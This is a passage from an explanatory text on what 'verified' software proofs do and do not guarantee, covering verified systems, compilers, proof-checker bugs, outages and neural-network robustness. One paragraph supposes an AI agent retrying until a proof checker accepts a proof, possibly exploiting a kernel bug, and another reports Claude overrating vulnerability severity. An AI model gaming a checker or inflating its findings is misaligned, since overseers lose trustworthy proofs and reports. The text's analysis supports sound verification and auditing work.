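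Verdi's programmers assumed that one call to recv would return a whole request. Suppose a client sends "PUT colour green" and the first call returns "PUT col". The linking code tries to decode this fragment, fails and crashes the server. The fix is to collect bytes until the request is complete. In terms of the joining rule, the proof showed that the server answers correctly (G) if every input is a complete request (A), but nobody had proved A. Short messages usually arrive in one piece, so casual testing would probably miss the fault.

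Most of the other bugs in the linking code also came from assuming too much about the network or disk. Verdi saves a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, which can deliver a packet twice. If an old update arrived again, the server reapplied it and overwrote newer data.

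One bug complicates the claim that the proved code was free of faults. When a Verdi server fell behind, the leader listed the entries the server lacked, using a function generated automatically from proved Coq code. The function called itself once for each entry, and each call used more of the stack, a fixed area of memory. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack ran out and the leader crashed. The proof was correct about the list the function returned, but it did not model stack memory. Fonseca and colleagues reasonably count this bug against the layer beneath the protocol, although the code that crashed did have a proof.

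The two specification bugs had no effect on users at the time. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once. If a client asks a counter to add 1, gets no reply and asks again, the specification allows the counter to rise by 2. The real server filtered out repeated requests, but when the researchers disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about this and did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved. In Chapar, an assertion in an example client tested a condition that was always true.

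A good way to find weak specifications is to break a program on purpose and see whether its proof fails. If the altered program behaves differently but still verifies, the specification allows the changed behavior. *MutDafny* (2025) automates this method for Dafny by making small changes, and evaluates it on 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs.

The bugs in the tools were potentially worse. IronFleet came with a 64-bit copy of the prover Z3 but 32-bit versions of the libraries it needed, so Z3 crashed when it started. The build tool stopped reading the output after a message that gave the number of errors, and missed the next message, which reported the crash. It therefore accepted every program, even one that asserted something false, and the build took about as long as usual. Interrupting the verifier by hand on Linux or macOS could also produce a report of no errors.

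Supporters of formal verification can point out that more than eight months of work, including a targeted search, found no protocol bugs in the proved protocols. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, and Lim found bugs in every Raft implementation that Antithesis tested. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components of the three, had no bugs in its linking code. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* points out that unverified systems probably have bugs of this kind too.

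But users depend on the whole server, and nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code could crash it or make it hang. Of the 555 bugs that the researchers sampled from the year of reports, 230 were in the storage on individual machines and 160 in management tools. The 12 protocol bugs were about 2% of the total, so perfect proofs of the protocols would not have prevented the other 98%. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the number of bugs in the verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have many more users and features.

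Most of the 16 bugs were in a few hundred lines where proved and unproved code meet. That is little enough code to test thoroughly, and the researchers' toolkit can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. The study is strong evidence for proving protocols, but it also shows that a server with a proved protocol should not be called verified until someone has tested or proved those lines too.

### Properties that parts have and wholes lack

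A joined system can also fail when every part meets its contract and no assumption is missing, because some properties hold for each part but not for the whole. Two programs that each need 600 MB of memory can run separately on a machine with 1,000 MB, but not at the same time. Two threads may each release every lock they take after finishing their work. But if one takes lock X and then Y while the other takes Y and then X, each can end up holding one lock and waiting forever for the second.

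Confidentiality is harder to handle because it concerns how different runs of a program compare. Its usual formal version is noninterference, which requires that what an unprivileged user sees does not depend on a secret. Suppose a program has the secret bit 1 and prints 1. Whether this is a leak depends on what the program would print if the secret were 0. A single run can show that traffic lights have broken the rule "never green at both ends", but showing that a program violates noninterference takes at least two, as *Hypercontracts* (2021) explains.

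If a rule about single runs holds for the model, a refinement proof shows that it also holds for the program, but confidentiality doesn't always carry over. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) gives the example of an operation whose specification lets it return either true or false. An observer who sees "true" learns nothing about a secret bit, because the specification allows either answer whatever the secret is.

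A programmer then writes the operation so that it returns the secret bit. The specification allows either true or false, so the refinement proof succeeds, but the program now reveals the secret completely. The specification protected the secret by leaving both answers possible, and the programmer was free to remove that uncertainty.

One solution is a stricter definition, under which any two runs with the same public input must give the same public output. The true-or-false specification fails this test because two such runs can give different answers. If a specification passes, so does any program that allows only some of its runs. However, the stricter definition also rejects harmless specifications that leave a visible choice open, such as which of two waiting users to serve first.

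Another solution is to add conditions to the refinement proof. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) requires the program to keep two properties of the specification. First, if a component must not send information to an observer, its steps change nothing the observer can see. Second, two states that look the same to the observer still look the same after the same step. For compilers, *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019) compares pairs of runs and requires that, at the start and end, two states of the compiled program look the same to an observer exactly when the matching states of the source program do.

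Such leaks also occur in standard components. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) examines a stack (a list where the last item added is the first removed) that several threads can use at once. This stack is a correct refinement of a simpler one whose operations each happen in a single instant. The example program never leaks its secret with the simpler stack, however the threads are scheduled, but with the concurrent one, an attacker who controls the scheduling can make a public variable reveal the secret.

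Joining two confidential parts can also create a leak that neither has alone. Suppose one part combines a secret bit with a random key bit using "exclusive or" and publishes the result, and another part publishes the key bit. Someone who sees only one of these outputs has a one-half chance of guessing the secret, but someone who sees both can always recover it by combining them the same way.

Here the contract "my output does not reveal the secret" is too weak for joining the two parts, because it doesn't mention the key that both use. The encrypting part's contract should include the assumption that nobody else reveals the key, which the other part would then visibly violate. *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (2010) addresses the same problem by comparing how well two programs protect a secret inside every possible larger program. *Compositional Non-Interference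 for Fine-Grained Concurrent Programs* (2019) gives a way to prove noninterference separately for each module of a concurrent program, using contracts that specify who may learn what.

seL4's confidentiality theorem covers the whole kernel but applies only between scheduling domains, which are groups of programs that take turns on the processor. A system designer who puts two mutually suspicious programs in the same domain therefore can't rely on the theorem to keep their data private from each other.

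### Compilers, hardware and language runtimes

Even when the parts fit together, the proof still depends on its trusted base, which is everything it assumes to be correct. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides this base into formal models of components, components with no formal model, and the tools that check the proof. seL4's published list of assumptions includes all three kinds, and most are specific enough to investigate.

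On Arm processors, for example, the seL4 proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct. It assumes that this code manages the processor's caches correctly, that the caches then have no effect on the kernel's behaviour, and that devices do not write to the kernel's memory. Many network cards can write incoming packets to memory without involving the processor. If a faulty driver gives the card an address inside the kernel, the next packet overwrites part of the kernel. A proof about C code cannot rule this out, because no C statement performs the write. The driver therefore needs its own proof, or the hardware must restrict where the card can write.

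The seL4 team acknowledges that its argument about virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that keeps programs out of each other's memory, relies partly on human judgment. The proof establishes a set of conditions under which the kernel's own memory behaves normally, but no machine has checked that the set is complete.

Engineers can avoid having to trust the compiler in two ways. One is to prove that a particular program's machine code matches its source code, as an automatic tool does for seL4's C code on some processors. This proof has to be repeated after each change, but it works with an ordinary compiler. The other is to prove the compiler correct once, as the developers of CompCert did.

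The Csmith tests found no bugs in CompCert's proved translation passes, but they did find bugs in other parts of the compiler. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a function that tests whether −1 is at most a value that can only be 0 or 1. The comparison should always be true, but the code CompCert produced evaluated it as false. The compiler probably treated both numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

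Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of stack memory, but the instruction's 16-bit field can hold at most 32,768. The model set no limit, so the proof did not rule out the instruction. The assembler rejected it, so no wrong program ran. Testing a model against real hardware can reveal such errors, and proofs sometimes do too, as when the xv6 project found a bug in the official RISC-V description.

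Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain that Coq turns most of CompCert into OCaml code, which an ordinary OCaml compiler then translates, so both Coq's code generator and the OCaml compiler must be trusted. They know of no fault in the generator that has made CompCert translate a program wrongly, but they show how a proof can fail to hold for the running program when Coq code calls OCaml code. Coq's proofs rely on functions always giving the same answer for the same input. An OCaml function that counts its own calls returns 1 on the first call and 2 on the second. Coq can prove that these two answers are equal, even though they differ when the program runs.

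Engineers can shrink the trusted base by checking an answer instead of proving the code that produced it. CompCert uses an unproved OCaml routine to decide which values to keep in the processor's few registers, where access is fastest, and then checks the result. This saves a lot of work because checking a proposed assignment is much easier than finding a good one.

Users of a proved compiler also have to use only the features its proof covers. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose developers compile their C code with CompCert and strictly avoid the compiler's unproved extensions. Every time someone builds CompCert from source, the computer rechecks its proof.

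Engineers can also remove part of the hardware from the trusted base. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's circuit design follows a contract of about 700 lines, which defines the behavior of part of the RISC-V instruction set and the information the processor may leak. The joining rule applies here too, because the hardware proof guarantees the contract and a proof about software assumes it. Once engineers connect the two proofs, they no longer have to trust the circuit design or the contract. They still have to trust the models of memory and the outside world, the proof checker, the tool that writes out the design for manufacture, and the chip itself, which no proof can show to be free of physical defects.

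Software in many languages also depends on a runtime, the code that manages memory and communicates with the operating system while a program runs. In 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved it correct. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with Claude and a set of fuzzing tools in April 2026. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn the code had been proved, which might have led it to give up early. More than 105 million runs found no memory errors in the proved code. They did find two bugs elsewhere. The archive reader, which had no proof, could make the program run out of memory, and the Lean runtime had a buffer overflow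 that affected every version of Lean 4.

The overflow came from an addition that wraps around, as in the old binary search. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, calculated as a 64-bit number. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes but then lets the program read up to n bytes into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger this, because the archive reader passed that size on without comparing it with the size of the file.

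The main theorem would not have ruled out this attack even with a perfect runtime, because the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can supply any file. Still, it is encouraging that so much testing found no memory error in the proved code. Engineers can remove the runtime from the trusted base by verifying the compiled program together with its runtime, with a theorem about the machine code. An easier option is to fuzz the runtime heavily, which benefits every program that uses it.

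### The proof checker

Trust in a proof also depends on the program that checks it. In Lean, Rocq and similar tools, a small kernel checks every step, so mistakes elsewhere in the tool should not matter. The kernel can have bugs too. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq (now Rocq), and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle, which seL4's proof uses.

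In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because its kernel had a bug.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that should be unprovable and from which anything else follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report, according to Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, whom skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In certain type definitions, the kernel failed to check a piece of information that later disappeared. Lean's normal input stage does check it, so exploiting the bug required sending a specially built definition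 directly to the kernel. An ordinary proof was very unlikely to exploit it by accident.

A week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in a different language, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. According to Lean (2026), the newest nanoda rejected the false proof, and users who might face dishonest proofs should update both checkers. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. A second checker therefore adds much less protection if it shares code or design with the first.

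AI makes such bugs more important. In 2022 Monniaux and Boulmé argued that a kernel bug was unlikely to undermine CompCert, because its developers would not try to exploit one and were unlikely to do so by accident. An AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof might find such a bug even if nobody intended it to. But AI also helps developers find the bugs first. Lean's release of 14 September 2026 fixed three soundness problems found when people used AI to attack the kernel.

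A bug in the checker is easier to recover from than a wrong specification. Once the checker is fixed, anyone can rerun it on all the old proofs. Those that pass no longer depend on the bug, but rechecking doesn't fix a theorem that states the wrong thing.

### Questions to ask of a "verified" system

An audit of SP1 Hypercube found several of these problems together. The software, made by Succinct, produces cryptographic evidence that a RISC-V program ran correctly. In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and Nethermind had verified 62 instructions in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, reports that the proofs for 51 of them were complete and correct.

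Of the other 11, three had no theorem, and six had proofs with unfinished steps. Four of those six also had specifications that wrongly described loading one byte, when the instructions load two or four. The theorem for another instruction required the same value to be both 0 and 1, so it proved nothing, though the instruction worked correctly.

The last of the 11 was a jump instruction, JALR. It should add two numbers and clear the last bit of the sum, so that a sum of 1,001 gives a jump to address 1,000. SP1 left out the clearing step and failed when the sum was odd. The theorem had excluded this case by assuming that the sum was a multiple of 4. A standard set of tests found the fault, and Succinct fixed it.

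Each of the 51 good theorems is about one step of one instruction. To conclude that a whole program runs correctly, one also has to assume that SP1 links these steps properly and keeps its memory consistent. Succinct listed both assumptions in its announcement, but a reader who saw only the number 62 would not know about them.

Outsiders can also find it hard just to compile a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An ordinary machine ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. The post advises readers to check what a theorem states and whether its code compiles before they rely on it.

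These questions cover the main ways in which a claim of verification can mislead:

- What exactly does the theorem state, and which ordinary inputs satisfy its assumptions?
- Which version and configuration does the proof cover, and do people run that one?
- For each assumption that one part makes about another, who has proved or tested it?
- Is there a theorem about the whole system, or only about its parts?
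- If the claim includes progress, memory use, timing or confidentiality, does a proof cover that property for the combined system?
- Does the proof fail when someone deliberately breaks the code?
- Which compiler, runtime, hardware model and proof checker does the proof trust, and how has anyone tested them?
- Has someone outside the project rebuilt the proof with up-to-date tools, looked for unfinished steps and run a second, independent checker?

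## Finding out what engineers know about a system's behaviour

Most conventional software has no proof of any strong property, so trust in it depends largely on what its engineers know. People who disagree about whether engineers "understand" a program often mean different things by the word. Suppose an online shop's code resends a payment request if the payment company has not replied within 5 seconds. An engineer could understand the shop's software in four ways, each of which requires its own evidence.

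| Kind of understanding | Question about the shop | Evidence that an engineer has it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a given line | What happens if the reply takes 6 seconds? | Correct answers for cases the engineer has never seen run |
| Tracing a given failure | Why did this customer pay twice? | A cause that brings the failure back when engineers recreate it and ends it when they remove it |
| Predicting the whole system | What happens on the busiest day of the year if the payment company slows down? | Predictions that engineers write down beforehand and that turn out to be right |
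| Knowing why the builders chose the design | Why 5 seconds and not 30? | Sound judgement about which changes fit the design, with reasons the builders would recognise |

Anyone who can read the code can explain the rule that the shop repeats a payment request if no reply arrives within 5 seconds. With the shop's records, the same person can probably trace a double payment to a reply that arrived after 6 seconds. The system's behaviour on the busiest day is harder to predict, because the rule alone does not show how repeated requests affect the payment company. They add work when the company is already slow, so more replies arrive late and the shop sends still more requests. The shop may have chosen 5 seconds because of a limit in equipment it scrapped years ago, and that reason may be known only to a former employee.

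### Reading and explaining code

Developers spend much of their time working out what code does. In *Measuring program comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018) recorded how 78 professional developers on seven projects used their computers over 3,148 working hours. They sorted the activity into navigation, editing, comprehension and everything else. Comprehension, which included inspecting a paused program and reading tutorials in a web browser, took about 58% of the developers' time on average. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on it than junior ones.

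The study measured time, so it doesn't show how often the developers reached the right explanation. The figure also includes time spent learning about tools and other people's libraries. But it is consistent with developers working out the part of a program they need when they need it, instead of keeping the whole program in their heads.

Measuring what makes code understandable is harder. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) found that function length correlates strongly with earlier measures of comprehension, so it may account for some earlier results. Comments also tend to appear in large, complex code that is hard to read. Researchers who ignored this could conclude that comments make code harder to understand, when developers may have written them where readers needed help.

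### Knowing why a program has its design

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers mainly produce a "theory" of the program. He thought this theory was the most important knowledge about the program, and that it existed in the programmers' minds rather than in the program's text. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world, justify why that part is the way it is, and see how best to adapt the program to a new demand.

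Naur's main example is a compiler written by one group, which a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its major proposals made no use of features that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design. The first group spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

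In Naur's other example, programmers who had worked for years on a 200,000-line factory-monitoring system diagnosed its faults almost entirely from the annotated code and what they already knew. The groups who ran the system at particular sites had full documentation and guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the experienced programmers could easily solve.

Naur concluded that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone needs to change it. Naur wrote that recovering the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and he usually preferred that a new team write a new program.

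Two cases, both chosen by someone arguing for a position, can't prove that something is impossible. They give much better support to Naur's weaker claim that reviving a program is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. For many purposes a different theory would be good enough, as long as it lets the new team predict the effects of its changes. The same standard applies to code written by an AI. Someone who accepts such code because it passes its tests may be able to explain any line of it without knowing why the program is structured as it is.

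If this knowledge is in people's heads, it matters how many people have it. A project's truck factor is the number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before the project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated it for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. For each file, they gave every developer a score:

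score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes the developer made to it, and A is the number of changes other people made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. The method then removes the author with the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the project's files have an author. If Ana is the only author of 55 files out of 100, removing her leaves at most 45 files with an author, so the truck factor is 1.

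The truck factor was 1 for 34% of the projects and 2 for another 31%. The highest was 57, for the Linux kernel without its drivers. These figures depend on the details of the method. An earlier version of the analysis, *What is the Truck Factor of popular GitHub applications?*, gave 46% and 28%. Including the thousands of installation recipes in Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, raises its truck factor from 2 to 250.

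The score also gives extra weight to creating a file. If Ana creates a file and then changes it 5 times, while Ben changes it 10 times, Ana scores 4.44 and Ben 4.36. The formula ignores dates, so Ana would still come first if she had left years ago. Some of the developers Avelino and colleagues surveyed objected to this. One, who works on the Clojure programming language, pointed out that with old enough code even the original author "will have to approach it with essentially fresh eyes".

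Developers from 62 projects gave usable responses to the survey. Those from 24 projects agreed that losing the people identified would cause trouble, 6 partly agreed, 27 disagreed, and 5 gave unclear answers. Two projects had already survived such a loss. A developer from one of them, homebrew-cask, credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers. Documentation was also the respondents' most common suggestion for coping with a loss. This counts against Naur's strongest claim, though Naur did think a program needed experienced colleagues who teach newcomers.

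Avelino (2018) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found that in 315 of them (16%), all the truck-factor developers had left at some point. A low truck factor means that few people wrote most of the files, but others may have learned how the files work by reviewing, testing or repairing them.

### Predicting what a large service will do

Large online services consist of many programs that different people keep changing. In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange operator IEX and Ohio State University met to compare failures in such services. Their report, *SNAFUcatchers' Winter storm STELLA*, starts from the premise that nobody can see running software directly. Engineers see screens, records and the results of commands, and infer the rest from a mental model of the system. Each engineer's model is incomplete, differs from colleagues' models, and goes out of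 date as the system changes. The report opens with "Woods' Theorem", which states that as a system grows more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. The theorem is a generalisation from experience and has no mathematical proof.

In one case, engineers wanted to set up a single test server. The installation failed because the stored version of Apache, a program that serves web pages, did not work with a new application. Someone changed the installation instructions to require the newest version. A tool that updated the company's servers every 10 minutes then began upgrading Apache on several hundred of them, and the new version failed to start. The engineers had believed that installing one server could not affect the rest. The site stayed up partly because the updating tool was broken on a few servers, which kept the old version.

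In another case, even simple commands on an important server took minutes to finish. The cause was a program outside the server that collected log messages but accepted them only occasionally, so messages piled up on the server. An auditing tool on the server recorded every command, and each command had to wait while the tool tried to write to the blocked log. The engineers considered a cause outside the server only late in the investigation.

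Minor events triggered these failures, but the underlying weaknesses had been present for weeks or months. Every team was surprised by some connection between parts of its own system, and a common reaction was "I didn't know that it worked this way." But each team got its system working again. SNAFUcatchers conclude that these engineers' skill lies more in correcting their mental models quickly than in having accurate ones to begin with.

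Engineers can fix a system without finding out why it failed. In the third case, a service that builds and tests software kept stalling. The team suspected a message service that an outside company ran, but the company told the team nothing was wrong. The team fixed the problem by moving to a new copy of the message service, but never received an explanation.

The companies chose these three cases themselves, and in each one the engineers had contained the damage. Problems that engineers foresee and avoid also leave no failure to investigate, so the workshop can't show how often engineers' predictions fail. But the cases do show that experts can be wrong about basic connections in systems they run every day.

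### Bugs that AI found in widely used code

A large search for bugs can reveal how much incorrect behaviour a program's maintainers have missed. Anthropic uses Claude to look for security vulnerabilities in open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible vulnerability | 37,966 |
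| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Only the 6,009 findings in the third row have been independently confirmed. Of the 5,087 reports to maintainers, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly, without outside review, so some may be false alarms. The outside firms have not yet reviewed the other 31,590 candidates.

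The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for all the candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reported that, as of May, the firms had reviewed 1,900 of 23,019 candidates. It also reported a warning from Echo, a software security company, that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample and may have been the most promising ones.

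The count of confirmed bugs also includes some that had already been reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code rarely runs. Claude also tended to overrate severity. Of the 27 published findings that Help Net Security discusses, Claude had rated eight as critical, but outside reviewers upheld only one of those ratings. Maintainers rated one of the other seven low because an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password.

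The confirmed and published bugs still include serious errors in some of the world's most used software, such as the Linux kernel, the OpenSSL encryption library and the nginx web server. A bug in the database PostgreSQL shows how one can remain in code that many people have read. Before logging in, a user's program can request either of two kinds of encryption. If the database refuses, the function that handled the request calls itself to handle the next one, and a pair of flags records which kind it has just refused. Refusing one kind sets its flag but clears the other. A program without a password can therefore keep alternating between the two requests until the function has called itself so many times that it runs out of memory for calls. Each line is easy to explain, but to find the bug someone has to think of the alternating sequence.

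These results are strong evidence that maintainers don't know everything their programs can do, but much weaker evidence that they can't understand the bugs once someone points them out. Maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the reported bugs by November, but Anthropic notes that patches take a long time to create, and many of the reports were recent.

### How AWS traced its October 2025 outage

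On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, disrupted many online services for more than 14 hours. *AWS's Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the failure in unusual detail. The outage began with DynamoDB, the database whose design Amazon's engineers had checked with TLA+, but the fault was in separate software that keeps DynamoDB's entries up to date in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses.

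In that software, a program called the Planner regularly produces new plans, which list the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put the plans into effect. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied. After it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older. With made-up plan numbers, the failure went like this:

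1. Enactor A checks that plan 10 is newer than the last plan, starts applying it, and runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produces many more plans, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 50 everywhere.
3. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main entry and replaces plan 50 with plan 10, relying on a check that is now out of date.
4. Enactor B deletes plan 10 because it is so old, which leaves the main entry with no addresses at all.

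Checking that a plan is new and deleting old plans are sensible rules. The fault comes from letting something else happen between a check and the action that depends on it, as with the ticket machine that issued the same number twice. Deleting a plan that was in use also stopped the software from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

DynamoDB became unreachable at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had traced the problem to DynamoDB's DNS entries by 12:38 a.m. and restored them by 2:25 a.m., but the outage continued. Another AWS program manages the physical servers on which customers rent virtual machines, and it has to check in with each server every few minutes. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so many had lapsed. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to re-establish contact with so many servers that its attempts expired before it could finish them, which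 created more work.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several remedies, engineers began limiting new requests and restarting selected machines at 4:14 a.m., and by 5:28 a.m. the program was back in contact with every server. A backlog of network settings then left many new virtual machines without a working connection. Automatic health checks tested some of these machines too early, marked them as faulty, and sometimes took working capacity out of service. Engineers turned off this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and the outage ended at 2:20 p.m.

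The outage, which began in Northern Virginia, also exposed a defect in Redshift, another AWS database. The defect made Redshift rely on a login service in that region, so some customers around the world could not query it for about an hour and a half.

AWS's engineers had not predicted the original fault, the failed recovery or some of the connections between services. Yet they found the source of the first failure in under an hour and could later explain it step by step. They switched off the faulty software worldwide until they could correct it, and planned new tests of the recovery process. This is the company's own account, but it is specific enough for an outsider to see why the fault would produce an empty entry.

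Maintainers do this kind of work every day when they fix reported bugs, and AWS has committed to publishing the contributing factors and remedies after its largest failures. *AWS's Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* does this for an earlier DynamoDB failure, in September 2015. Engineers can often explain the part of a program that failed without understanding the whole, which matters for any comparison with neural networks. But large outages are relatively easy to explain, because many experts work on them and the failure usually lasts long enough to examine. A rare fault that disappears within seconds is much harder to trace.

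### What NASA could not rule out in Toyota's software

In 2010, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA for help with complaints that Toyota cars accelerated without the driver wanting them to. In these cars, sensors and software connect the accelerator pedal to the throttle, which controls engine power. *NASA's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) examined whether the electronics could be responsible.

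NASA's team had unrestricted access to the design, the source code and Toyota's engineers. From April to August 2010, its software specialists studied the engine-control program of the 2005 Camry, which had more than 280,000 lines of code. They used three tools that search code for common mistakes, the model checker Spin, and a tool that calculates the longest time a task can take. They also built models of the main throttle functions and compared them with test equipment and real cars. Toyota used its own coding rules, so the team needed special checks and had to inspect some code by hand.

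The team found no software fault that could open the throttle by itself, but it limited this conclusion to the tools it had used. It also described a software failure that would fit the complaints, in which the main processor opens the throttle while still controlling fuel and ignition normally, and the monitoring system misses it. The team searched the code for a path to this failure and found none. NASA judged the electronics an unlikely cause of the large accelerations, but warned that not finding proof that they were the cause "does not mean it could not occur".

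The hardware tests found one fault. A tiny "whisker" of tin had grown between two contacts in the pedal of a car whose owner had complained, and it partly connected the signals from two sensors. In some conditions this made the car respond jerkily to the pedal and bypassed a safety mode that limits the throttle. But releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, and the brakes worked fully, so this fault alone did not explain the most serious complaints.

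The team could not trace those complaints to a cause because it never found a car that would repeat the behaviour. Drivers reported unintended acceleration about once in every 1.4 billion miles. NASA had six cars from owners who had complained, and driving all six at 60 miles an hour day and night would have taken about 440 years to cover that distance. The cars also kept no record of what the software was doing just before an incident. NASA had mostly drivers' descriptions of past events, whereas AWS's engineers could examine an empty DNS entry while the failure was still going on.

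Some public statements about the study were more careful than others. The US Department of Transportation quoted NASA engineer Michael Kirsch as saying that NASA had "found no evidence" that faulty electronics caused large unintended accelerations. *IEEE Spectrum's NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes the Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, making a stronger claim, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

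NASA's evidence supports Kirsch's statement but not LaHood's. There were good reasons to doubt that the electronics were to blame. For example, complaints rose after news coverage but did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. But ruling out the software completely would have required a proof that no combination of inputs and timing could open the throttle while the pedal was released. Four months of searching for faults, even with full access to the code, did not provide that proof.

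## Checking what has been proved about a neural network

In one respect, a neural network is easier to reason about than Toyota's engine program. After training, its weights are fixed and it computes a single mathematical function. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. A basic network has no loops, so it always finishes. But it has no named parts with contracts, so a proof usually has to deal with the whole network at once.

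### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. If f(x) is the label the network gives to input x, then f is robust at x₀ within distance ε when

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x such that |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here i runs over the numbers in the input. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. If ε is one step on that scale, each number can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same. This allows up to 3³⁰⁷² photos, a number with 1,466 digits, and a proof covers all of them.

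The definition of robustness doesn't require the label to be right. A network that labels every photo "cat" is robust on every input, much as a program that always returned the same value satisfied Blanchard's first specification of max. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly and for which a tool has proved the label robust.

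### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest way to prove robustness is interval bound propagation, which applies the range analysis used on ordinary programs to a network. It starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every unit in turn. This small network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

The network's answer is "stop" if y is positive and "go" otherwise. At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and y is 2, so the answer is "stop". The table shows the ranges for two values of ε.

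| Quantity | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.6 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| x₂ | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| h₁ | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| h₂ | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0 to 2.2 |
| y | 0.4 to 3.6 | −0.4 to 4.2 |

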